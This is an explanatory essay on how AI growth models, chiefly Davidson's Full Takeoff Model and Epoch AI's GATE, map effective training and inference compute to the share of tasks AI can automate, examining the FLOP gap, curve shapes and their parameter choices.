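# How growth models map effective compute to the share of tasks AI can automate

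## Effective compute, task thresholds and the automation curve

Several economic models of artificial intelligence contain an automation curve, a function that maps effective compute to the share of human work tasks that AI can do. Effective compute is the amount of computation behind the most capable AI system, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. Forecasters have decades of data on computing power but very little on how many more tasks AI can do with each increase, so the shape of the curve is mostly an assumption.

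Three models matter most here. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive work to being able to do all of it. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines what happens to wages as machines take on more complex tasks, perhaps up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task a human can. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), a larger model built at the research organisation Epoch AI, follows money from investment in chips and research, through automation, to economic output and back into investment.

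### Effective compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step on a computer, such as one multiplication. Training an AI system means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, and the total number of FLOP this takes is the system's training compute. The simulations in *GATE* start in 2025, when the largest training run uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. For example, 10^28 is three OOMs larger than 10^25.

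A raw count leaves out the fact that algorithms improve, so that developers can reach the same performance with less computation. The models handle this by treating better algorithms as if they were more chips:

effective compute = software efficiency × physical compute

In Davidson's example, one FLOP with 2025 software is equivalent to ten FLOP with 2020 software. A training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would then count as 10^27 effective FLOP in 2020 terms, as if the developer had kept the 2020 algorithms and done ten times as much computation.

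The tenfold figure is only an illustration. *GATE* cites three studies from 2020 to 2024 that measured how fast the computation needed for a given level of performance was falling. Two found halving times of 16 and 9 months for image recognition, and the third found about 8 months for language models. If the halving time is about a year, effective compute per FLOP grows 32-fold over five years. Davidson deliberately assumed slower progress for the algorithms that would matter for AGI, with efficiency doubling every two and a half years, which gives a factor of four over the same period. That now looks too cautious, because according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), both compute and algorithms have advanced faster than he expected.

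*GATE* acknowledges a drawback of representing all algorithmic progress with a single multiplier. An innovation might cut the compute needed to train a small system by a factor of two and a very large one by a factor of ten. Some techniques, such as training a small model to imitate a big one, greatly reduce the compute needed for existing abilities but do little to create new ones. In either case, better software would bring some tasks closer to automation and leave others where they were, but the single multiplier brings all tasks closer by the same amount.

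### From thresholds to a curve

Suppose that every task has a threshold, the effective compute at which AI first becomes able to do it. Take ten imaginary tasks, A to J, of equal importance:

| Effective FLOP | Tasks with this threshold | Share of tasks AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | A | 10% |
| 10^27 | none | 10% |
| 10^28 | B | 20% |
| 10^29 | C | 30% |
| 10^30 | D, E | 50% |
| 10^31 | F, G, H | 80% |
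| 10^32 | I | 90% |
| 10^33 | none | 90% |
| 10^34 | none | 90% |
| 10^35 | J | 100% |

The right-hand column is the automation curve. It is nothing more than a running total of the middle column: to find its height at 10^31, count the tasks whose thresholds lie at or below 10^31. In the language of statistics, the automation curve is the cumulative distribution of the thresholds. Writing x for the base-10 logarithm of effective compute,

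f(x) = share of tasks whose threshold is at or below 10^x

The slope of the curve is the threshold density, the share of tasks whose thresholds fall within the next order of magnitude of compute. Going from 10^30 to 10^31 adds thirty percentage points because three thresholds lie in that range. A hundredfold increase from 10^32 to 10^34 adds nothing, since it crosses no thresholds. With thousands of tasks, the stepped curve becomes nearly smooth and the density becomes the derivative of f. Any automation curve therefore implies a distribution of task difficulty, whether or not its author intended one. For example, a curve that bends sharply upwards at 10^31 implies that many tasks are almost equally difficult.

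Korinek and Suh state this identity explicitly. They rank tasks by complexity i, let Φ(i) be the mass of tasks with complexity up to i, and call its derivative φ(i) the density. Machines can do every task below an "automation index" I, which rises over time. However, Korinek and Suh define complexity as the computation a machine needs to carry out a task, while Davidson's thresholds are amounts of computation spent on training a system that can do it. *GATE* also starts from training computation but lets extra run-time computation make up for some of it, within limits. In one worked example, a hundredfold increase in run-time computation is equivalent to a tenfold larger training run.

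The horizontal axis is logarithmic because effective compute grows by multiplication. For the largest training run, Davidson treats it as the product of software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent. The growth rates of these factors add up, so if each is steady, effective compute moves the same distance along the axis every year. Davidson put the average speed at about half an OOM per year from human investment alone, before AI speeds up its own development. At that pace four OOMs take eight years, so distance along the axis roughly corresponds to time. A linear axis would be unreadable, because if it ran to 10^36 FLOP across a page ten centimetres wide, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would sit less than an atom's width from the left edge.

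Whether thresholds are "evenly" spread also depends on the choice of axis. If they are spread evenly over the logarithm of compute (a log-uniform distribution), each OOM makes the same number of new tasks automatable, and the curve is a straight line on a log axis. If they were spread evenly over compute itself, nine tenths of all tasks would become automatable in the last OOM before full automation.

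### What "share of tasks" means, and what "can" means

In the table, each task counted for a tenth. Davidson instead weights each cognitive task by its economic value in 2020. He defines cognitive tasks as any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely. This includes some of a plumber's work and nearly all of an analyst's. On his rough figures, world output is about $100 trillion a year and half of it goes to labour, so AI able to automate 20% of tasks could add around $10 trillion. Fixing the weights at a past date matters because a task's share of spending tends to shrink once machines do it cheaply. With up-to-date weights, the measured share of automated work could fall while AI was getting better.

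The other two models do not weight tasks by value in this way. *GATE* places tasks along a line of length one and has them all enter production symmetrically, so a share of tasks is a fraction of the line's length. Korinek and Suh count "atomistic" tasks, which are far smaller than anything in an official job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' facial expressions. In their view the list of such tasks does not change, so even a new job like prompt engineering is made up of existing tasks, such as defining a goal, writing, reading and evaluating.

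Weighting tasks by economic value can change the automation curve substantially even if every threshold stays the same. Suppose task J accounts for 28% of economic value and each of the other nine tasks for 8%. At 10^32 effective FLOP, AI can still do every task except J, but the value-weighted share is 72%, compared with 90% if all ten tasks had equal weight.

Davidson says that AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from making the needed changes to software and workflow, and could make them within a year if they prioritised it. To "readily automate" the task, there must also be enough computing power to run AI copies in place of everyone now doing it. Neither definition requires anyone to have made the switch. The curves in the other models also describe what is possible. In GATE, AI takes over a task only where the benefits exceed the costs, and Korinek and Suh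 consider a society that keeps priests and judges human after machines could replace them. A survey of what firms use AI for today therefore gives, at best, a lower bound on the height of the curve.

### The full-automation requirement and the FLOP gap

The full-automation requirement, T, is the amount of effective compute at which the curve reaches 100%. In the table it is 10^35, and task J alone determines it. Davidson's best guess was 10^36 effective FLOP, in 2020 terms. *GATE* uses 10^36.5 by default and allows values from 10^33 to 10^41. For some of the distributions Korinek and Suh consider, T does not exist, because there are always harder tasks left.

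Figures for T mean little without a base year. GATE takes its default from an estimate made for 2020 algorithms but sets software efficiency to 1 at the start of 2025, and its notes on the parameter don't mention a conversion. If a FLOP had become ten times as valuable between 2020 and 2025, the same estimate would be 10^35.5 in 2025 terms. That one-OOM error would be small relative to a range of eight OOMs, but it would amount to about two years at Davidson's rate of half an OOM per year.

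Davidson defines the FLOP gap as the number of OOMs between AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can perform all of them. He admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, might be enough to reach 5%, while at 50% AI could already be transforming the economy. His best guess for the gap is 4 OOMs, and he considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible. *GATE* uses the same term, but its formula measures the gap from the point where automation starts to rise above its initial level up to T. Elsewhere it expresses the gap as a fraction of the distance between today's largest training run and T, so FLOP gap figures need to be converted to a common definition before they are compared.

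With equal weights on the ten tasks, AI can automate 20% at 10^28 and 100% at 10^35, so the gap is 7 OOMs. With the extra weight on task J, AI passes 20% only at 10^29, and the gap shrinks to 6 OOMs. The gap doesn't determine the shape of the curve between its two ends. A straight line from 20% at 10^28 to 100% at 10^35 would reach 54% at 10^31, but the table shows 80% there, and the last task isn't automated until 10^35.

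### From one threshold to a whole curve

The picture behind these models predates them. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) imagined a "landscape of human competence" with arithmetic and rote memorization in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Advancing computer performance slowly floods this landscape like rising water. The share of land under water at each level is an automation curve, and the area between two neighbouring contour lines is the threshold density. Moravec estimated the computing power of the whole brain, about 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), which he expected cheap computers to reach in the 2020s, but he did not estimate how much of the land lies at each height.

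Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, also looked for a single number, but for training an AI rather than running one. TAI is transformative AI, roughly AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. Epoch AI divides the forecast into the questions of how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms and when someone could afford it. Cotra's main family of estimates started from the computation the human brain performs. Their medians ran from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP depending on the "horizon length", loosely how long the system has to work before it gets a useful signal about how well it did. She also thought that systems trained only on short horizons could probably automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of economically valuable work, which hints at a second, lower point on the automation curve.

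One threshold is enough to forecast a date, but not to model the years before it, which are the focus of the later models. In Davidson's simulation, AI that can do some research tasks speeds up software and hardware progress. This raises effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks. The feedback shortens the passage from 20% to 100% automation by a factor of about two and a half, and to calculate it he needs to know how much AI can do at every point along the way. Korinek and Suh need the whole distribution for another reason. In their model, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to capital accumulation, and they can fall well before all tasks are automated. GATE, which cites Davidson as its inspiration for this part, needs the curve to calculate output and investment year by year.

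*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes the same line of models, from Moravec through Cotra to Davidson and GATE, but sets the compute requirement for AGI by extrapolating a benchmark that measures the length of coding tasks AI can complete. Its authors think this is better evidence than comparisons with the brain. The change affects where the automation curve ends much more than its shape before that point.

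Davidson, Korinek and Suh, and GATE all assume that tasks can be put in a single order by the compute needed to automate them. Each task has one threshold, and a system that can do a given task can also do every task with a lower threshold, regardless of its training data or intended use. Moravec's flood has the same property, since the water level is the same everywhere. *GATE* concedes that this is a simplification which ignores, for instance, the difference between manual and cognitive work. Without this assumption, though, the share of tasks AI can do would not depend on effective compute alone, so it could not be drawn as a single curve against compute.

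## A straight line over log compute in the GATE model

A model that puts tasks in a single order must also specify how far apart their thresholds lie. GATE spaces them evenly over the logarithm of effective compute, so its automation curve is flat at first, then rises in a straight line, and goes flat again once AI can do every task. Epoch AI describes the curve as "piecewise linear in log compute" in its online documentation.

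### Three pieces and two kinks

Let x be the base-10 logarithm of effective compute, Δ the FLOP gap in OOMs, and f₀ the share of tasks already automated when the simulation begins. The climb starts at s = log T − Δ, and the curve is

- f(x) = f₀ for x up to s
- f(x) = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (x − s)/Δ for x between s and log T
- f(x) = 1 for x above log T

In the middle piece, (x − s)/Δ is the fraction of the gap that AI has crossed, and 1 − f₀ is the share of tasks left to automate at the start. Halfway across the gap, AI can do half of those remaining tasks. If f₀ is 10%, AI can then do 55% of all tasks.

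The middle piece has a constant slope of (1 − f₀)/Δ. Since the slope is the threshold density, the tasks that AI couldn't do from the start must have log-uniform thresholds between 10^s and T. The other tasks' thresholds are zero in GATE. With GATE's default settings, each extra percentage point of tasks takes about 16% more effective compute, whether AI can already do 15% of tasks or 95%.

*GATE* describes the curve as smooth. It is continuous, so the share never jumps, but the slope changes abruptly at a kink at each end of the climb. Between the kinks, tasks become automatable at a constant rate as log compute increases. The economists Benzell and Fradkin, in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast, call the curve a sigmoid and take one of its parameters to be the position of the inflection point. The shape roughly resembles an S, but it has no inflection point.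 An S-shaped curve is steepest in the middle and gentle near both ends, which means that many tasks have similar, middling thresholds, and GATE has no such cluster.

### The default numbers

GATE users set Δ as a fraction of the distance from the largest training run at the start of 2025 (about 10^25.7 FLOP) to T (10^36.5 FLOP). That distance is 10.8 OOMs, so the default gap fraction of 0.55 makes Δ 5.9 OOMs. The share of tasks AI can automate therefore starts rising near 10^30.6 FLOP and increases by about 15 percentage points per OOM.

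Epoch AI based the value of 0.55 on forecasts, cited in *GATE*, that AI could automate a substantial amount of work within a decade. On current trends, compute grows by about 5 OOMs in a decade, which would put the largest training run at around 10^30.5. The distance from there to T is roughly 0.55 of the total distance. The permitted range is 0.4 to 0.8. The lower end is based on the idea that 2 OOMs might take AI from insignificance to automating half the economy, so 4 OOMs would be enough to automate all of it. Doubling the figure in this way already assumes a straight line. The upper end assumes that automation starts to rise after 2 more OOMs. *GATE* describes the evidence for this parameter as weak, and none of these arguments involves measuring the threshold of any task.

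The default for f₀ is 10%, based on two calculations. Spending on computing rose from nothing to about 0.1% of world output by the 2000s, and in GATE's production function, about 10% of tasks must be automated to account for that rise. Separately, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) estimated that automation and new tasks produced a net change of roughly 10% in the task content of production between 1987 and 2017. Benzell's complaint that the number came from nowhere is a little unfair, but both calculations are about computers and machinery in general, not about what AI systems can do. The simulation also starts with some tasks automated for a practical reason. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to run AI would otherwise have no value at the start.

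Because the gap is a fraction of a distance, changing T also changes the slope. If T is 10^33, the lowest value allowed, the gap shrinks to 4 OOMs and the curve climbs 22 points per OOM. If T is 10^41, the gap is 8.4 OOMs and the curve climbs 11 points per OOM. A user who raises T because they think full automation will need more compute than Epoch AI expects will also slow the climb, unless they lower the gap fraction to compensate. Epoch AI lists T and the gap fraction among the parameters that most affect the model's results.

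*GATE* is also inconsistent about the gap in two ways. A heading in the appendix gives the default fraction as 0.52, while the table and text beneath it give 0.55, a difference that changes the gap by only a third of an OOM. More importantly, the appendix defines the gap as the distance from 20% automation to T, as Davidson does, but the curve starts climbing from 10%. If 5.9 OOMs is the distance from 20% to 100%, the climb has to begin earlier, near 10^29.8, and the slope falls to 13.5 points per OOM. If it is the distance from the kink, as in the curve's formula, AI reaches 20% at about 10^31.2. The gap by Davidson's definition is then 5.3 OOMs, compared with his best guess of 4, though his figure covers only cognitive tasks.

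### Inference compute and the cost of running a task

So far x could have been the size of the largest training run, but GATE also counts the run-time computation, or inference compute, that can make up for a smaller run. A system might use it to reason for longer, or to try many solutions and keep the best one. The conversion is

compute on the curve = training compute × (maximum inference multiplier)^(1/m)

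In the exponent, m is the number of OOMs of inference compute that can replace one OOM of training compute. By default, m is 2 and the maximum multiplier is 10^5, so GATE treats every training run as 10^2.5 (about 300) times larger than it is. Of the maximum's 5 OOMs, 4 come from scaling up inference and 1 comes from the opposite trade, training a system for longer so that it needs less compute to run. The figure of 4 is the middle of a range that varies by type of task.

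| Effective compute on the curve | Training run needed with maximum inference | Share of tasks AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 10^28.2 | 5 × 10^25 (start of 2025) | 10% |
| 10^30.6 | 10^28.1 | 10% |
| 10^31 | 10^28.5 | 17% |
| 10^32 | 10^29.5 | 32% |
| 10^33 | 10^30.5 | 47% |
| 10^34 | 10^31.5 | 62% |
| 10^35 | 10^32.5 | 77% |
| 10^36 | 10^33.5 | 92% |
| 10^36.5 | 10^34 | 100% |

The reasoning behind the gap fraction doesn't seem to account for this shift. It places the first kink about a decade of compute growth ahead. But inference covers 2.5 of the 4.9 OOMs on the first day of the simulation, so training runs only have to grow by the remaining 2.4, which takes less than five years at half an OOM per year.

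The curve has a second job, which is to help set the cost of running AI on each task. GATE numbers the tasks from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest), so the threshold of task i can be found by reading the curve backwards, from a share of tasks to an amount of compute. The yearly compute needed to replace one worker on task i is

running cost = max(1, threshold of i / largest training run)^m × 10^(15 + 9i)

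The first factor is a penalty for using a system that has had too little training for the task. The second is the minimum compute the task requires. This ranges from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest tasks, a figure based on software that reads printed characters, to 10^24 for the hardest, somewhat above an estimate of how much computation the human brain does in a year.

The task halfway along the line needs at least 10^19.5 FLOP a year per digital worker, and its threshold is 10^33.2. A training run of 10^31.2 is a hundred times too small, so the compute needed to run the task is multiplied by a penalty of 100², or 10,000. GATE estimates that 10^28 FLOP a year was available for running AI in 2025. This would be enough to run about 300 million digital workers without the penalty, but only about 30,000 with it. So a task can count as automatable long before AI does much of it. Raising the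 task's threshold by one OOM would also multiply the compute needed to run it by a hundred while the penalty applies.

Epoch AI published two outside reviews of the model, and both question this part. Greenblatt asks whether including inference compute makes any difference. A different T could reproduce its effect on the curve itself, because multiplying every training run by the same constant has the same effect as lowering T by 2.5 OOMs and keeping the gap fixed. But leaving it out would remove the penalty, and with it the period in which AI can do a task only at great expense. The other review asks for a clearer justification of the trade-off. In GATE, more training makes hard tasks cheaper to run, yet AI companies generally charge more for each unit of text from their largest models. Both could be true if a larger model needs fewer steps to solve a problem, but the reviewer wants the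 paper to explain this with numbers.

### Rival curves that stop short

A single imaginary decision-maker, the social planner, chooses all investment in GATE. By default, the planner knows the whole automation curve in advance, including that AI will eventually do every task. An optional add-on replaces this certainty with a set of alternative curves, five by default. Each alternative matches the true curve up to some ceiling and then stays flat. With a ceiling of 80%, no amount of compute would automate the hardest fifth of tasks.

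The planner gives each curve a probability and invests to maximise expected welfare. Once AI can do more tasks than a curve's ceiling allows, the planner rules out that curve and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Suppose the planner starts with a 50% chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80%, and a 20% chance that it reaches all of them. When AI passes 50%, the formula in *GATE* raises the last two probabilities to 60% and 40%, which keeps their ratio at three to two, as Bayes' rule requires. Epoch AI's documentation uses the same example but splits the discarded 50% evenly between them, which gives 55% and 45%. In both versions, the planner becomes certain of full automation once AI passes 80%.

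According to the paper, the rival curves must match the true curve up to their ceilings because the planner would otherwise see immediately that they were wrong. That is correct within the model, where the planner observes the share of automatable tasks without error. But it means the planner can never be unsure how steep the climb will be, or whether it will be straight. The planner learns nothing while the curve is flat at 10%, and during the climb learns only that it hasn't stopped yet. Real investors have a harder problem, because they cannot observe the share directly and have to guess the slope as well as the ceiling.

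The add-on makes investment more cautious, but it doesn't change what AI can do. The true curve is always the one with the highest ceiling. The paper requires that ceiling to be 100% of tasks, but the documentation lets users put all the probability on a lower one, in which case AI can never automate some tasks.

### Is a straight line a reasonable default?

*GATE* justifies the straight line on grounds of tractability and adds that the rest of the model would work with any other curve. To find the best path for the economy, the solver adjusts five independent choices for each year of a horizon that is typically 160 years long. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a model with over forty parameters and calls the solution method "clunky". A straight line helps with a problem this large because it takes one line of algebra to evaluate and another to invert.

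But this argument supports simple curves in general. A logistic curve, the standard S-shape, is also easy to invert and has no kinks, which should suit a solver that works by following slopes. GATE's solver can have difficulty if users make the gap too small, because automation then becomes "jumpy". The straight line's advantage over the logistic is that it reaches 100% at T, whereas a logistic curve only approaches 100%.

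A better argument is that people can see what they are disagreeing about, because the curve's three parameters have plain meanings: how much AI can do now, when it will be able to do more, and when it will be able to do everything. The second reviewer on Epoch AI's site makes a similar point about the whole model, arguing that writing down functional forms is valuable because it provides "a starting point to argue about".

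One could also defend the line as a neutral choice, since it spreads tasks evenly across the gap in log compute. Concentrating tasks in one part of the gap would require a reason to think that many tasks are about equally hard, and GATE doesn't specify which tasks are automated first. Statisticians often use a log-uniform distribution for a quantity when they don't know its order of magnitude.

I think this argument is weaker than it looks, because not knowing where the thresholds are doesn't mean they are evenly spread.

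If all tasks shared one threshold, equally likely to lie anywhere in the gap, the expected share of automatable tasks would rise in a straight line, even though the actual curve would be a single vertical step. A simulation run on the expected share would therefore show a gradual transition that happens in none of the possible cases. The line also spreads thresholds evenly only inside the gap. Below 10^30.6 there are no thresholds apart from the initial block, and just above that point they are at full density.

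In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Benzell objects that little justifies the line's shape. He considers the conversion of compute into automated jobs the essential question and wishes more thought had gone into it. Fradkin adds that nobody has any idea what the gap fraction is, yet lowering it from 55% to 40% delayed the model's surge in growth by a year. Neither proposes a different curve, and the lack of evidence would count against most alternatives too. Still, the criticism is fair, because the model treats chip supply and research spending in much more detail.

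A more specific objection is that GATE's straight line ignores the difference between cognitive and physical tasks. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) works through an economy with one task of each kind, in which the physical task needs far more compute. AI takes over the cognitive task first, and people keep the physical one for a long time afterwards. The compute in this example is for running AI, not training it, but if training thresholds followed the same pattern, the automation curve would have a long plateau in the middle, which GATE's line leaves out. *GATE* cites a lack of good measurements and the extra computation required as reasons for ignoring the difference.

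Greenblatt says the model's assumptions effectively ignore superhuman speed and quality. On the automation curve, training beyond T has no benefit, and in the simulations the compute devoted to training falls to zero once AI can do every task. Full automation may also be hard to reach. *GATE* cites research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs somewhere beyond 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. By default, full automation takes a training run of 10^34 effective FLOP, which would still be 10^30 physical FLOP if software reached the default maximum of 10,000 times its 2025 efficiency.

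### The flat stretch and AI in late 2026

The first flat piece is the easiest part of the curve to check. It implies that AI can't do any new tasks until training runs reach about 10^28.1 effective FLOP, roughly 230 times the largest run at the start of 2025. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude per year, runs would reach that size in late 2029, so the curve should still be flat at the end of 2026. Faster investment would bring the date forward.

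The evidence points to steady improvement instead. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged AI output on more than 6,000 kinds of workplace task. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, leading models produced work usable without edits about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that has continued, the success rate is now close to 80%.

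These percentages can't be read as heights on the automation curve, because a success rate of 70% might mean that AI reliably does 70% of the tasks or that it succeeds seven times out of ten on every task. The study also covers only tasks with a substantial text component, chosen because a language model seemed likely to save time on them. But even if such tasks made up only a third of the economy, and success rates translated directly into shares, a ten-point gain would raise the whole curve by about three points, whereas GATE's default curve doesn't shift upward at all.

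The share of tasks AI can automate today is much harder to estimate than the direction of the curve. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) contrasts two results from 2025. On GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, AI beat human experts more than half the time in some occupations. But the AI agents of the time could automate less than 3% of a set of complex projects collected from freelancers. One bad step can make a whole project fail, so the share depends heavily on how large a "task" is. GATE's 10% was derived from spending on computers, so the fact that it lies between these figures is not evidence for it.

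The flat stretch may not be a harmless approximation. To support its gap fraction, *GATE* cites a study suggesting that current AI systems can already automate some tasks that older ones could not, which implies thresholds in the region where the default curve has none. However, *GATE* says in a footnote that the kink marks the point where automation starts to rise "materially", which leaves room for small gains before it.

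Users can remove the flat stretch and keep the straight line by setting the gap fraction to about 0.77, which is within the permitted range. The climb then begins at the level of inference-adjusted compute reached at the start of 2025, and the share of tasks AI can automate rises by about 11 percentage points per OOM, or about 5 points a year at half an OOM per year. But because T stays fixed, starting the climb earlier makes the whole line less steep. Adjusting the model to fit evidence that AI is already taking on easy tasks would therefore make it predict slower progress on the hardest tasks, even though that evidence has no bearing on them.

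## A table of thresholds in the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model builds its automation curve from a table of the effective compute at which AI can do 0%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of cognitive tasks. Users choose the full-automation requirement T and the FLOP gap, and a fixed template determines the other levels. The curve gets steeper as AI approaches full automation, so a tenfold increase in effective compute adds more automatable tasks late in the process than early on.

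### From two inputs to a whole curve

The two inputs are called full_automation_requirement and flop_gap in the readme of Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, the code behind the simulation. The template divides the gap into seven equal steps, or units, on a log scale, so each unit multiplies effective compute by the seventh root of the gap. With Davidson's best guess of a 10,000-fold gap, a unit is a factor of about 3.7, or 0.57 orders of magnitude.

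Each level of automation lies a fixed number of units below T. If a level is k units down and the gap is Δ OOMs, then

log threshold = log T − k × Δ/7

The 20% level, where the gap starts, is 7 units down. The template then continues for another 3.5 units, or half the gap, before it reaches 0%. With T at 10^36 and a gap of 4 OOMs, it gives these levels:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Units below T | Effective FLOP | Slope up to the next level (points per OOM) |
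|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.5 | 10^30 | 8.75 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 10^30.6 | 8.75 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 10^31.1 | 11.7 |
| 20% | 7 | 10^32 | 17.5 |
| 50% | 4 | 10^33.7 | 21.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 10^36 | 0 |

Between these levels, the code interpolates linearly in the logarithm of compute. The curve is therefore made of straight segments with four different slopes, while the climb in GATE is straight with a single slope. For example, AI can do 30% of tasks at about 10^32.6, which on this scale is a third of the way from the 20% level to the 50% level. Because the simulation contains only dozens of tasks, the share actually rises along this line in small steps.

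Starting from 10^30, successive OOMs of effective compute add about 9, 11, 17.5, 19, 22 and 22 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can automate, so the slope at the top is about two and a half times the slope at the bottom. GATE's default adds 15 points per OOM throughout its rise.

Most of the bend is in the lower part of the curve. A straight line from 20% at 10^32 to 100% at 10^36 would reach 54% where the table has 50%, so the two are close above 20%. Extended below 20%, the line would reach zero at 10^31, but the table starts one OOM earlier.

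According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the core of the simulation is three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each takes a level of automation as an input, so the table helps determine both economic output and how fast effective compute grows. Davidson assumes that research tasks are somewhat easier to automate than tasks in the wider economy.

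The code reuses the same template to space out the compute needed to run AI on each task. For the most demanding task, Davidson starts from 10^17 FLOP per second with 2020 algorithms, then adjusts for the advantages AI would have over human workers. In ordinary production, he allows a factor of three because AI needs no sleep or leisure and a factor of two for better motivation.

### Why the curve steepens

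Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which his 2023 summary condenses, bases the shape of the curve partly on how little money AI was making. AI that could readily perform 1% of cognitive tasks would be worth around $500 billion a year, or 1% of the world's wages, but estimates of actual AI revenue ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion. Davidson inferred that recent OOMs of training compute had unlocked very few tasks, and thought later ones would very likely unlock more.

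Revenue, like any measure of current use, gives only a lower bound on what AI could readily do, but the inference doesn't depend on an exact figure. If AI could do less than 1% of tasks after decades of growth in computing, and will be able to do all of them at some finite T, the curve must get steeper somewhere.

In the table, the curve is steepest over the hardest half of tasks and then becomes flat. The revenue figures don't support that part of the shape, because a curve that rose quickly in the middle and levelled off before T would fit them equally well.

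Davidson also had doubts about the lower part of the table, which puts 1.9 OOMs between 1% and 20% automation, roughly half the distance between 20% and 100%. His best guess was that the first distance is about as large as the second, or larger. He used the shorter distance because it lets users choose a larger gap without contradicting what AI could already do.

In his example, T is 10^30 and the gap is 4 OOMs, so the 20% level is 10^26. If the distance from 1% to 20% were also 4 OOMs, the 1% level would be 10^22. Developers had already completed training runs of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the AI of the time should have been able to do far more than 1% of tasks and add far more than $500 billion a year to output.

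The template only partly solves this problem. With the same T and gap, its 0% level is at 10^24 FLOP, so a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP should still produce AI that can do about 4% of tasks, worth around $2 trillion a year. The share falls below 1% only if the gap is at most about 3.75 OOMs, compared with about 2.75 OOMs if the distances were equal. The extra OOM is not quite enough for Davidson's own example.

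The conflict between low values of T and large gaps also affects the model's main results. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an analysis that draws 10,000 samples of the parameter values. The incompatible combinations lower the median gap from 4 OOMs to about 3.3. As a result, the median time to go from 20% to 100% automation falls to about four years, compared with five under the best-guess settings. With Davidson's preferred spacing in the table, even more of the large gaps would have conflicted with the AI that already existed.

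Davidson suspected that the size of the gap matters more than the exact shape of the curve, although he suggested testing alternatives such as a log-normal distribution of thresholds. One test is to use his preferred spacing, in which the distance from 1% to 20% roughly matches the distance from 20% to 100%. This stretches the lower part of the table but leaves the 20% and 100% levels unchanged. Full automation then arrives a little over two years earlier, because AI starts attracting investment and helping with research sooner. That is a modest change for a forecast that originally put full automation around 2040, but it comes entirely from the part of the curve below 20%, which the gap does not measure.

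### Percentage points and doublings

A forecaster who updated the model in early 2025 describes the curve in nearly the opposite way, saying that AI passes through the lower levels of automation quickly and the higher levels more slowly. For example, the forecaster says that going from 1% to 10% is easier than going from 50% to 60%. This is wrong, because in the table the first step takes 1.03 OOMs and the second takes 0.46. The forecaster also says that AI gets from 1% to 5% faster than from 20% to 40%. This is right, since the steps take 0.46 and 1.14 OOMs, but it compares a gain of four percentage points with a gain of twenty.

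The description works better if progress means doubling the share of tasks AI can do:

| Rise in the share of tasks | OOMs needed | OOMs per ten percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% to 5% | 0.29 | 1.14 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 20% to 40% | 1.14 | 0.57 |
| 40% to 80% | 1.94 | 0.49 |

Each doubling of the share takes more compute than the last, even though each percentage point takes the same amount or less, because each doubling covers twice as many points as the one before. Doublings would take equal amounts of compute only if the slope also doubled each time, but in the table it rises only by a factor of two and a half from bottom to top.

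Percentage points are a more natural measure than doublings in this model because Davidson weights tasks by economic value, so one point represents the same amount of paid work anywhere on the curve. Doublings might suit a company whose AI sales are growing from almost nothing, but when automation rises from 1% to 2%, people still do nearly all the work they did before. The choice of measure had little effect on the update, since the forecaster also tried a smoother curve and the date of full automation barely changed.

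### Harder tasks and an earlier wake-up

The template produces strange results when a user changes their mind about only the hardest tasks. In the simulation, investors "wake up" to AI's economic potential once AI can automate 6% of cognitive tasks, a threshold set at 10^30.7 by default. Davidson guessed that worldwide spending on computation would then grow by about 22% a year.

Someone could have good reasons to raise their estimate of the effective compute needed for the hardest tasks a thousandfold, while still expecting AI to be able to do the easiest 20% at 10^32. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, can take much more compute than training on text. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 4 OOMs more training compute than GPT-1, an early language model with a similar number of parameters. If language models could handle the easier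 tasks but the rest needed training like AlphaStar's, T would rise and the 20% level would stay at 10^32.

To enter this belief into the model, the user raises T from 10^36 to 10^39 and the gap from 4 OOMs to 7. The simulated wake-up then happens about two and a half years earlier, even though the user never said that any task had become easier.

This happens because a gap of 7 OOMs makes each unit a full OOM instead of 0.57. The 10%, 5% and 0% levels lie 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 units below the 20% level, so a longer unit lowers all three. The 5% level falls from 10^30.6 to 10^29.5, and the 6% level falls from 10^30.7 to 10^29.7. A shift of one OOM equals two and a half years of growth at 0.4 OOMs per year, about the rate Davidson expected once AI developers could no longer increase their share of the world's chips.

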